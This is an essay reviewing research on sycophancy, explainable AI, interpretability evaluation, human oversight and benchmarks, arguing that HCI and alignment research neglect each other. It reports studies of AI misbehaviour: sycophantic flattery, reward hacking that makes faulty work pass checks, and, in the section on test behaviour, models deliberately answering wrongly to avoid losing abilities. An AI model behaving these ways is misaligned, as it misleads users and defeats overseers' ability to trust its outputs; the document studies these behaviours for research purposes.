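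The cause may also depend on what researchers count as sycophancy. The title of a 2026 taxonomy, cited in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), calls it a "fragmented construct". In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues distinguish two behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model they tested did this before any assistant training, and deferred more to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. The other is giving up an answer when the user objects without offering a reason or an alternative. Models rarely did this before assistant training, but did it more often at every stage afterwards.

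By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that models without assistant training gave up between 59% and 78% of correct answers under pressure. But their simulated users could also present arguments and citations, which might well persuade a model that would ignore a bare objection. The evidence therefore suggests assistant training produces at least one kind of sycophancy. Researchers have not settled how much of it comes from approval. Blank and colleagues, whom Yao and colleagues cite, found that models' tendency to give in to objections grows mainly during preference training.

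### What does sycophancy do to users?

Much of this research tests models without measuring how people react to them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) names this problem in its subtitle, "The Missing Human-in-the-Loop". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both the models and people's reactions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*.

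The researchers first gave 11 language models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or might do. Overall, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger when people only imagined being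 in a conflict, up to 2.04 and 1.45 points.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for advice. They often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the behaviour, although OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

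The preference for sycophantic replies repeats what Fogg and Nass found about flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the 1997 study. They showed about 800 people the same kinds of reply, but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the conflict. This supports Fogg and Nass's claim about human and computer flattery better than their own experiment could. Cheng and colleagues' main finding, that affirmation from a machine makes people less willing to apologise, has no counterpart in the 1997 study, so the *Science* article independently extends the older work rather than reinventing it.

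The main article's 62 references don't include Fogg and Nass, even though they include several CHI papers and a 1982 dissertation on people's social responses to computers, and one of the article's authors works at an HCI institute. Sharma and colleagues don't cite Fogg and Nass either, though they do cite another article from the same journal. Different vocabulary is a poor explanation for the omission, because Fogg and Nass's title contains the word "sycophants". At least one researcher from the older tradition noticed the connection. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) warned that chatbots would flatter their users, and pointed readers to Mishra's own 2006 experiment on praise from computers.

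Fogg and Nass's experiment also had a neutral group, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation only with disapproval. Some of the difference they found may therefore exist because criticism made people more apologetic, rather than because flattery made them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. A group that thought about the conflict without receiving any reply could have helped separate the two effects.

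## Did explainable AI go through the same problem first?

Explainable AI research tries to make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Its researchers had much the same problem, as they built tools for people without making much use of research on people, and critics were objecting to this by 2017. The neglect is easier to document than the gap between HCI and alignment, because several groups have counted how often explainable AI papers test their explanations with people.

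### A reading list from 2017

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They compared this to "inmates running the asylum", a phrase from Alan Cooper's book about programmers who design software to suit programmers. For evidence, they reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which had 23 articles suggested by people in the field. They excluded a survey of psychological research and five other articles they judged off topic, which left 17.

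Each paper received two scores. The first was for its use of social science. A paper scored 1 if it cited research that used data from human behaviour to study how people explain things, and 2 if it also based its own method of generating explanations on such research. The second score recorded whether the paper evaluated its explanations with data from human behaviour.

| On-topic papers | Yes | No | Unclear or not applicable |
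|---|---|---|---|
| Cited research on human explanation | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Evaluated explanations with human data | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The paper's text mentions only four papers that cited relevant social science, but four papers score 1 and a fifth scores 2 in its table. Three papers were surveys or position papers with no method to test. Four of the other 14 used human data.

The scores for individual papers show that no on-topic paper both cited research on human explanation and reported evaluating explanations with human data. Four papers reported only an evaluation and five only cited the research, though two of those five had nothing to evaluate. Two of the four with evaluations had links to HCI, one through the Intelligent User Interfaces conference and the other through a CHI workshop. The papers come from a short reading list, which Miller and colleagues themselves call "merely illustrative".

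They also describe what the other researchers could have learned. For example, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. If someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window, "because he was hot" doesn't help if they expected him to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that too. This finding could make a programmer's job easier, because the system has to identify only the difference between the two cases, not every cause. But the system also has to work out which alternative the person had in mind.

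### How many papers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) did a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read those papers, excluded 16 as off topic and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

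They also say Miller and colleagues found no empirical testing in any of the 23 papers, but Miller and colleagues' table contradicts this.

The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly much too low. Abstracts are short, and authors may leave out a human study reported in the body of the paper. The search terms were also narrow, requiring a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". "Study" and "participants" were not on the list, so the phrase "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched. The 18,254 papers could also include many that merely applied an existing explanation method, for example to find out which measurements a flood forecast depended on. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers without the human terms.

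They argue that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people. But an earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), found user studies in 22% of papers, about thirty times the rate their search found. It covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading AI and data conferences between 2014 and 2020. The two figures describe different sets of papers, and standards may be lower outside the leading conferences. But Nauta and colleagues looked for human studies in the papers themselves, so theirs is the better estimate for new methods at conferences where alignment researchers also publish.

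About 20% of the explainable AI papers included a user study, a low rate for a field whose purpose is to help people understand something. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant subject, or about 5% of all the papers. From 2016 to 2020 the proportion that relied only on examples fell, so researchers were measuring more, but the proportion with a user study stayed about the same.

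Many of the human studies were also weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

Reading the critics may not have helped much either. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues, and six of those included a human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the rest. Eleven papers are too few to prove anything, but an alignment paper could likewise cite HCI research without changing its methods. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues were still repeating the complaint about inmates and the asylum in their 2025 paper *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*.

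### Data scientists and their own tools

It might seem safe to skip human tests if the users are technical experts. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, provide evidence against this. They studied data scientists, who are among the main intended users of explanation tools, and presented the results at CHI. (Suh and colleagues' search would probably have missed this study, because its title and abstract contain none of the required pairs of words.)

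Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data and watched 11 other data scientists work through it. Each participant had a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools for explaining it. One tool plots the effect of each input in a model designed to be easy to read. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of a more complicated model.

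In one of the problems, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions spiked at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One who didn't said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three job categories with different names were the same, but ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today. On average, participants caught about two and a half of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as catching one. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

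The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they considered it about as ready for use as the others did. Few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. For each type of chart, fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the scores meant, and roughly half did not understand them at all. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

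Kaur and colleagues describe their participants' behaviour with the human factors terms "misuse" and "disuse". Most participants relied on the tools too much, while two gave up on them because the tools were unclear. The results fit the finding that explanations can increase overreliance. But no group worked without a tool, so the study can't show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse. It does show that expertise was not enough for people to use the tools properly.

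Kaur and colleagues wrote that HCI and machine-learning research on explainable AI had developed "somewhat independently". HCI researchers had published guidelines on making complex systems intelligible as early as 2001.

### When does an explanation need a human test?

Some machine-learning researchers did look to HCI. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation, and compared the most demanding one with normal practice in HCI. The levels could apply as follows to the doctor who asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe together:

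- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. Researchers would measure whether an explanation helps doctors catch the system's wrong answers.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and usually ordinary people. Participants might read the explanation and try to predict what the system will answer in a new case.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers would measure something that stands in for quality, such as the length of the explanation.

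Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the third level most appropriate once human experiments have shown that a type of explanation works. They also accept it when a method is not yet mature or when human experiments would be unethical. Miller and colleagues agree that not every paper needs a human study.

There are also good reasons not to rely on people's opinions, and Nauta and colleagues collect several. People tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, even if the model did something stranger. They also can't tell by looking whether an explanation is true of the model. Some methods explain an image classifier by highlighting parts of the picture, and the highlights can closely resemble the output of a program that only finds edges. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", whatever the model used. Even within HCI, Saul Greenberg and Bill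 Buxton warned that testing a design on users too early can kill a good idea.

Researchers need to test the model to find out whether an explanation is faithful, and test people to find out whether it is useful, because an explanation can be either one without the other.

### Explanations of a network's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. AI safety motivates much of this research, so it is a good place to see whether alignment researchers have avoided the earlier problem. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept.

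Each feature then needs a description, which often comes from another AI system. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure. A language model reads pieces of text that activate a feature, writes a description of it, and uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other text. This is very similar to the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for people, but with a language model as the participant. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a good score may therefore show only that the language model is good at guessing.

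Feldhus and Kopf report that human evaluation is less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related research on language. They suggest this is because it is difficult and expensive for people to label a component that responds to several unrelated things, and because the field has traditionally produced explanations for experts. Still, seven of the 19 studies in their table of evaluation methods used human judges. That is a higher proportion than Nauta and colleagues found, but the table illustrates methods and is not a representative sample. The judges mostly assessed qualities of the descriptions, such as accuracy or readability, and did not use the descriptions to complete a task.

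Recent human tests are often small checks of this kind. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no training in the field judged whether features were interpretable, to reduce the bias of researchers rating their own results. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to assess two neurons. At that rate, one person would need more than 2,000 hours to assess 10,000.

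Automated scores are therefore hard to avoid, and some researchers use people to check them instead. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers marked which images contained the concept named in a description, for 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Their answers ranked five description methods in the same order as an automated score. The result was less reassuring in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), where 15 crowdworkers applied written descriptions of a model's objectives to its answers. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.497 with a language model's, so either set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. An automated score may thus be good enough to compare methods but a poor guide to whether people understand a particular explanation.

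A few studies have people use the explanations. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two-hour sessions looking for features connected with a model's mistakes. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts and includes a 13-question test of what they learned.

The test closest to alignment researchers' concerns comes from explainable AI. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether 100 people could work out an AI agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. They were right 53.0% of the time with the best method and 34.9% with the next best. With another method, they consistently mistook one goal for another. The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the survey, so specialists might do better. Still, checking only whether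 the explanations were faithful to the agent could easily have missed the participants' mistakes.

### Do researchers need to test explanations on themselves?

Researchers can test many claims about a network's internal workings without human participants. If they think a component is responsible for a behaviour, they can disable it and see what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a component's necessity as the share of performance lost without it. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the component and 30% without it, the component's necessity is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Adding participants would not improve this measurement. Some applications, such as an automatic monitor that reads a model's internal activity, may not need anyone to understand an explanation either. Suh and colleagues also concede that human evaluation is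 probably unnecessary when scientists use explanations to discover how something works and other experts can check the result directly.

But some claims are about the researchers as well as the network. If a laboratory expects its safety team to find dangerous flaws by reading explanations, the outcome depends on whether the team reads them correctly. Kaur and colleagues' participants also worked with models for a living. Interpretability researchers may know their own tools much better, but someone could test that assumption. Doctors, auditors and others may eventually use the tools too, and Barez and colleagues warn that explanations that make sense to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other fields.

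Barez and colleagues include human interpretability among their five criteria for judging such research, and define the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If researchers correctly predict a model's behaviour 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one, the explanation's usefulness is 0.15. A negative score would mean the explanation had misled them. Barez and colleagues also suggest asking people to find the cause of an error or propose a fix. However, their priorities for particular methods are less demanding. For sparse autoencoders, they recommend checking that people and models describe features consistently, a check that two people who share a misunderstanding could pass.

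They call human evaluation a bottleneck because it is slow, expensive and subjective, but these objections apply mainly to rating every feature and much less to testing whether a tool helps. Researchers could plant a known flaw in several models, give the tool to half of a group of colleagues, give the other half only ordinary access to the models, and compare how many flaws each half finds. The half without the tool would be the comparison group that Kaur and colleagues lacked, and the answers would be objectively right or wrong.

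## What has HCI research missed in alignment work?

HCI researchers also overlook alignment research, sometimes even when they study how people oversee AI systems. There is less evidence for this than there is about explainable AI, but the reference lists of four recent papers on human oversight give some idea of what is missing.

### Four reference lists

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors read conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on at least five a week. They found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their feedback made any difference. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of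 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then designed interfaces that would have made the job easier.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to attack an AI system through the people who oversee it, such as stealing their passwords or bribing them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for oversight. Two of its 20 contributors, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg, complained in 2017 that explainable AI researchers made too little use of social science.

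| Paper | References | Titles that mention scalable oversight, reward hacking or sycophancy | Other alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues (tutoring) | 87 | 0 | 4 |
| Faas and colleagues (grading) | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Ditz and colleagues | 83 | 0 | 3 |
| Gaube and colleagues | about 85 | 0 | 1 |

A paper's title may not show that it is relevant. Ditz and colleagues cite the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which discusses both scalable oversight and reward hacking. They also cite a 2025 paper on "amplified oversight", which resembles scalable oversight in that AI simplifies a task until people can supervise it. But their paper belongs to computer security at least as much as to HCI, and most of its authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Three of the four alignment papers in the tutoring study's list are by members of the same team.

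These four papers are far too small a sample to represent HCI. Markus Langer, a psychologist, co-wrote all of them, so their citations mostly reflect what one group of collaborators reads. Some other HCI researchers do cite alignment work. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' paper on sycophancy, and a 2026 study of overreliance on chatbots cites several alignment papers.

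The omissions matter most where HCI researchers arrive at an idea that alignment researchers have already tested. In the tutoring study, Faas and colleagues expect more autonomous AI systems to "demand oversight that scales". They suggest that software could group and summarise similar conversations so that tutors could review patterns instead of single chats, though they recognise that this would depend on accurate summaries. Alignment researchers had already tested a related kind of help, model-written critiques, and found signs that models can detect flaws they fail to point out to people, which would be useful to know when designing the summaries.

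### What happens if feedback trains the system?

The tutors wanted to see the assistant change in response to their feedback. Faas and colleagues used the feedback to update it once, and expect that more frequent updates would make the work more satisfying. This is good advice for the tutors, but regular updates would also optimize the assistant for their approval, which could lead to reward hacking.

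Suppose the tutors rate conversations with a thumbs up or down, as they suggested for some cases, and approve those in which the student reaches the right answer. One version of the assistant asks guiding questions. Of 100 students, 60 reach the answer, and 45 can solve a similar exercise alone the next day. Another version gives increasingly obvious hints until the student repeats the answer. Now 90 students reach it, but only 30 can solve the similar exercise. Training on the tutors' ratings would favour the second version, although its students learn less. A quicker way to give ratings could make this happen sooner.

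The actual study ran little risk of this, because the tutors gave more detailed feedback than a vote and a single update leaves little opportunity to exploit that feedback. The lecturer also wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed what students saw.

Reward hacking also undermines the assumption that errors are random, so that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than usual for the next reviewer to catch. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of errors, two reviewers will both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But suppose training has left a share s of errors that no reviewer can see, and each reviewer misses a share m of the rest. Two reviewers will then both miss

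s + (1 − s)m².

If every reviewer misses the same 25% of errors (s) and each independently misses about 6.7% of the rest (m), one reviewer still misses 30% of errors, but adding a second only reduces this to about 25%. A study with one reviewer per conversation could not distinguish the two systems, even though a second reviewer would be well worth hiring for the first system and nearly useless for the second.

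How many such errors remain depends partly on how developers train the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training through debate reduced reward hacking in models that learn from an AI judge instead of human raters. In a related experiment, accuracy improved but reward hacking got worse. The paper also cites 2025 evidence that reward hacking can lead to "emergent misalignment", in which learning to cheat at one task makes a model behave badly in others. HCI researchers usually can't find out how a company trained its model, but they can test people on errors the model actually makes instead of planting errors at random.

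### Can users tell a good answer?

Some HCI researchers no longer assume that users can recognise a good answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but didn't make the one check that would have revealed a hidden fault. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. The paper recommends helping users notice when the evidence they have can't support their conclusion.

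Alignment research adds that training can change how much a piece of evidence is worth. Suppose 80% of an agent's programs are correct, all the correct ones pass a user's usual tests, and 20% of the faulty ones pass too. A program that passes is then correct with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 95%.

If developers reward the model for passing these tests, it may learn to write faulty programs that pass them. If 80% of the faulty programs now pass, the probability that a passing program is correct falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), or about 83%, even though the model makes no more mistakes than before. A user who had learned how far to trust a passing test would now trust it too much. A more serious form of this problem occurred when RLHF made models' wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

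### Does the system stay the same between studies?

CHI papers rarely give readers enough information to tell whether they are using the same system. In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 4,077 CHI papers from 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "language model" and "ChatGPT", and found 152 relevant papers. They also checked 200 of the excluded papers and found one more, which suggests the search missed roughly 20 in total.

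In 139 of these 153 papers (91%), the authors acknowledged some limit on the validity of their research. Pang and colleagues recorded only what authors admitted, and many of the admissions were routine, such as having few participants, so the figure doesn't mean that 91% of the studies were unsound.

In 130 papers, researchers used or studied OpenAI's closed GPT models, which the company can change without explanation. Of the 146 papers in which researchers prompted a model, 59 did not include the prompts. Someone who tried to reproduce one of these studies might be testing a different model with different instructions, and would have no way to tell.

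Many CHI authors knew that models change. Some warned that changes beyond their control would prevent exact replication, or that results from GPT-3.5 might not hold for GPT-4. But many also built their systems so that the model could be replaced, and some expected other or later models to do as well or better. That expectation is reasonable for accuracy but less so for oversight, because a more accurate model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

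Pang and colleagues sorted the concerns raised in the HCI papers they reviewed into 22 categories, from hallucination to environmental harm. None of the categories covers sycophancy, reward hacking or models that behave differently when tested. The most common complaint about models' performance, made in 26 papers, was of unspecified errors or biases. Some papers may have mentioned sycophancy under a broader heading, and the papers came out before much of the evidence on these problems did. Still, when a paper doesn't specify an error, readers can easily treat it as random noise.

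Gaube and colleagues discuss model drift, in which a model's performance worsens over time, and suggest that developers monitor for it and retrain the model if necessary. This would help when a medical model's patients no longer resemble those in its training data. But if developers retrain a model to satisfy the people overseeing it, they may select for errors that those people miss.

A model can also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In a 2024 alignment paper by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, which Ditz and colleagues cite, models read documents saying that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Some models then gave wrong answers to questions they could have got right. The scenario was contrived and the stakes were spelled out, but a model might also recognise a test from invented names or unusually tidy files. A laboratory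 study with made-up tasks could then measure how well people oversee the model's behaviour in tests, which may be better or worse than its behaviour in ordinary use.

HCI's field studies partly protect against this. The students in the tutoring study had real exercises to finish, so their conversations with the assistant were ordinary use and contained few signs of a test.

### Simulated participants

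Some HCI researchers use language models in place of people. In 11 of the papers that Pang and colleagues reviewed, a model acted as a participant or user, for example by commenting on the usability of a design. In 10 of these, the researchers justified this choice and tested it in some way. Pang and colleagues warn that models are unlikely to portray some groups faithfully, and that simulating people takes away their chance to consent to the research. They also say that checking a simulation properly may take more effort than the simulation saves.

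In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. Models' answers then differed noticeably from people's, even those of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on people's responses in psychological research. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new application, which would remove much of the saving from using models instead of human participants.

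*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested algorithms that learn a person's preferred writing style, first with 30 people and then with GPT-4o acting as a participant. The model's writing and judgements showed hints of bias and a lack of depth, and Gröner and Chiou concluded that it did not simulate people accurately. They present this as a case study, not a verdict on simulated participants in general, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026.

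*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a more modest use. Researchers give a draft question to simulated participants from different demographic groups and read the model's reasoning to see whether it interprets the question consistently. This is easier to defend because the simulation only helps improve the question, and the evidence still comes from the people who answer it later.

Alignment research gives another reason to be cautious about simulated participants. These are usually chatbots trained on people's approval, so they may praise a poor design for the same reason that they praise a poor essay. If the same model runs both the simulated participant and the system under test, the participant may be especially likely to accept that system's errors as correct.

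Studies can also use simulation in less obvious ways. In the grading study, Faas and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the programming students' answers and then grade them. Real students might have made stranger mistakes, or learned to write whatever the grader rewarded.

### How much does this matter for present products?

HCI researchers could reply that they study the products people use now, which often fail for simpler reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that agents that operate a computer for their users still have substantial deficiencies, and that systems perform better when people can step in. People also know things that an agent doesn't, such as their own preferences or a change of plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that these users have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its choices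 and anticipating the consequences, and that they often can't keep up.

Much basic work on oversight also remains to be done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most discussion of oversight is largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI in real settings. Researchers can reasonably find out what programmers check before studying how a deceptive model might get past those checks.

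The tutoring study supports this reply. Its tutors struggled mainly with boredom, an unclear goal and a lack of contact with students. They gave inconsistent feedback, noticed this and asked for a common standard. Research on reward hacking could not have provided that standard, because somebody first had to decide how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues add that without a fixed standard, nobody can measure how well an overseer detects errors.

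The reply works better for some problems than for others. A model's ability to recognize tests probably matters little in a study of whether people can find the stop button. Sycophancy and convincing errors are harder to set aside, because companies train chatbots on people's approval before HCI researchers build anything with them. A paper about whether oversight is tolerable work can reasonably leave all of this out. Gaube and colleagues have less justification for leaving it out, because their framework covers AI systems in general, and in it successful error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are, which training can change.

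## What has the divide cost the evaluation of AI systems?

The complaint that the divide has damaged AI evaluation contains three claims: that evaluators seldom study people using AI systems, that this has led them to wrong conclusions, and that it happened because alignment and HCI researchers don't read each other's work. Human studies were certainly rare until the end of 2023, and there are documented cases of evaluators drawing wrong conclusions from poor measures. There is much less evidence that the citation gap was the cause.

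### How many safety evaluations involve users?

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) sorted published safety evaluations into three layers. Capability evaluations test what a model produces, for example whether it makes false statements about vaccines. Human interaction evaluations study the people who use it, for example whether they come to believe those statements. Systemic evaluations look for effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. Most of the published evaluations tested capabilities, and the other two kinds were rare.

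*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger review by a team at Google DeepMind, covered more than 200 evaluations from January 2018 to mid-December 2023 and found much the same pattern. The team included "human-computer interaction" in its search terms, so it did not miss human studies simply by searching in machine-learning vocabulary. But it searched only in English, and some of its material came from companies' announcements of new models, which mostly describe capability tests.

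In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) drew 11 studies of people interacting with language models from the same collection, about one in twenty of its evaluations. They may not have used every study that qualified, so the true share could be higher.

The researchers added ten studies from elsewhere and looked for patterns in all 21. Most had people read a model's output or chat freely with the model, and few had people plan or write something with its help. Most tested only one system or one type of task. Even the human studies that existed therefore provided little evidence about how people supervise AI while doing their own work.

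These reviews are a poor measure of alignment research because they define safety broadly. For example, 95 of the evaluations that Rauh and colleagues collected concern toxic output or the unfair representation of social groups. The reviews also stop at the end of 2023, and experiments with human participants have become more common since.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looks for different weaknesses in alignment research itself, checking ten papers for five good practices. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result.

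Navaie presents this as a pilot. One person coded all ten papers, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is still under way. None of the ten had independent verification, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of papers that do. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common, which is reasonable if the ten papers are typical. But none of the five practices concerns human participants, and a human study that nobody had replicated would also count as lacking independent verification, so the pilot can't show whether alignment researchers study people too little.

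### Do benchmark scores predict how well people do with AI?

A shortage of human studies does little harm if tests of the model alone lead to the same conclusions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether they do, using 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers have widely used as a benchmark. In their main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some had to attempt each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, while others could use it immediately.

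Chang and colleagues also tested both models without users. In the usual method, a model receives the full question and answer options and must reply with a single letter. On average, the models' scores under this method differed by 21 percentage points from the accuracy of people using the same model. When the researchers let the models answer in their own words, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the difference therefore came from an artificial answer format, which a developer could change without recruiting participants.

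The rest came from what people did. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Users often described a problem less completely than the benchmark did, so the model had less information. But they sometimes noticed errors in a model's reasoning, and Llama made more of these errors than GPT-4o.

As a result, the benchmark overstated the stronger model's advantage. GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points when the models worked alone. With users, the gap was 9 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 for those who tried the question first. A school that used the benchmark to choose between the two would still have picked the better model, but overestimated the benefit to its students by a factor of three to five.

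The benchmark was even less useful for predicting which questions people using the model would get wrong. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, so the model's accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in users' accuracy. Chang and colleagues would have expected a correlation of at least 0.88 if users had been as accurate as the model on each question. Adding people's accuracy without the model as a second predictor raised the correlation to no more than 0.63.

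The participants were answering someone else's exam questions for ten cents per correct answer, and people with a real problem might explain it more carefully. Both models are also old, so the gaps may be different in size for current models. Still, the experiment shows that a benchmark can measure a model accurately and mislead anyone who wants to know what people will achieve with it.

Replacing the participants with simulated users would be cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained a model on part of their data to imitate users, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on other questions from the same study by 22 to 26 points. But the training required thousands of human conversations, and the model might do worse with a new chatbot or a different kind of task.

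HCI researchers routinely give people a task and measure how well they do it, so an HCI researcher would probably have run such an experiment early on. But machine-learning researchers also had a warning from their own field. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Lee and colleagues tested language models with users on five tasks and found that the model with the better benchmark score did not always help people more. Chang and colleagues built on that paper. After 2022, anyone who wanted to evaluate models with users could have learned how without reading anything from CHI.

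### What would psychometrics have changed?

Some flaws in benchmarks have nothing to do with users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing venues and found that only 16.0% came with any statistical testing.

Without such tests, readers can mistake chance for progress. Suppose one model gets 80% of 100 questions right and another gets 84% of a different 100. The margin of error on the four-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the second model may well be no better. With 1,000 questions each, the margin would shrink to about three points. Psychologists and HCI researchers would routinely report this margin, but so would researchers in almost any experimental science.

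A test can give precise scores and still measure the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotypes based on which words a language model associated with each other. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could look prejudiced for knowing that Norway exports salmon. Psychometricians, who develop and check psychological tests, would have had experts review each item for relevance before anyone used the test. That review would have been enough to catch the salmon pair, and it needs no experiment on users. Psychometricians would also check whether the test's scores agree with other measures of prejudice and predict how the model treats people.

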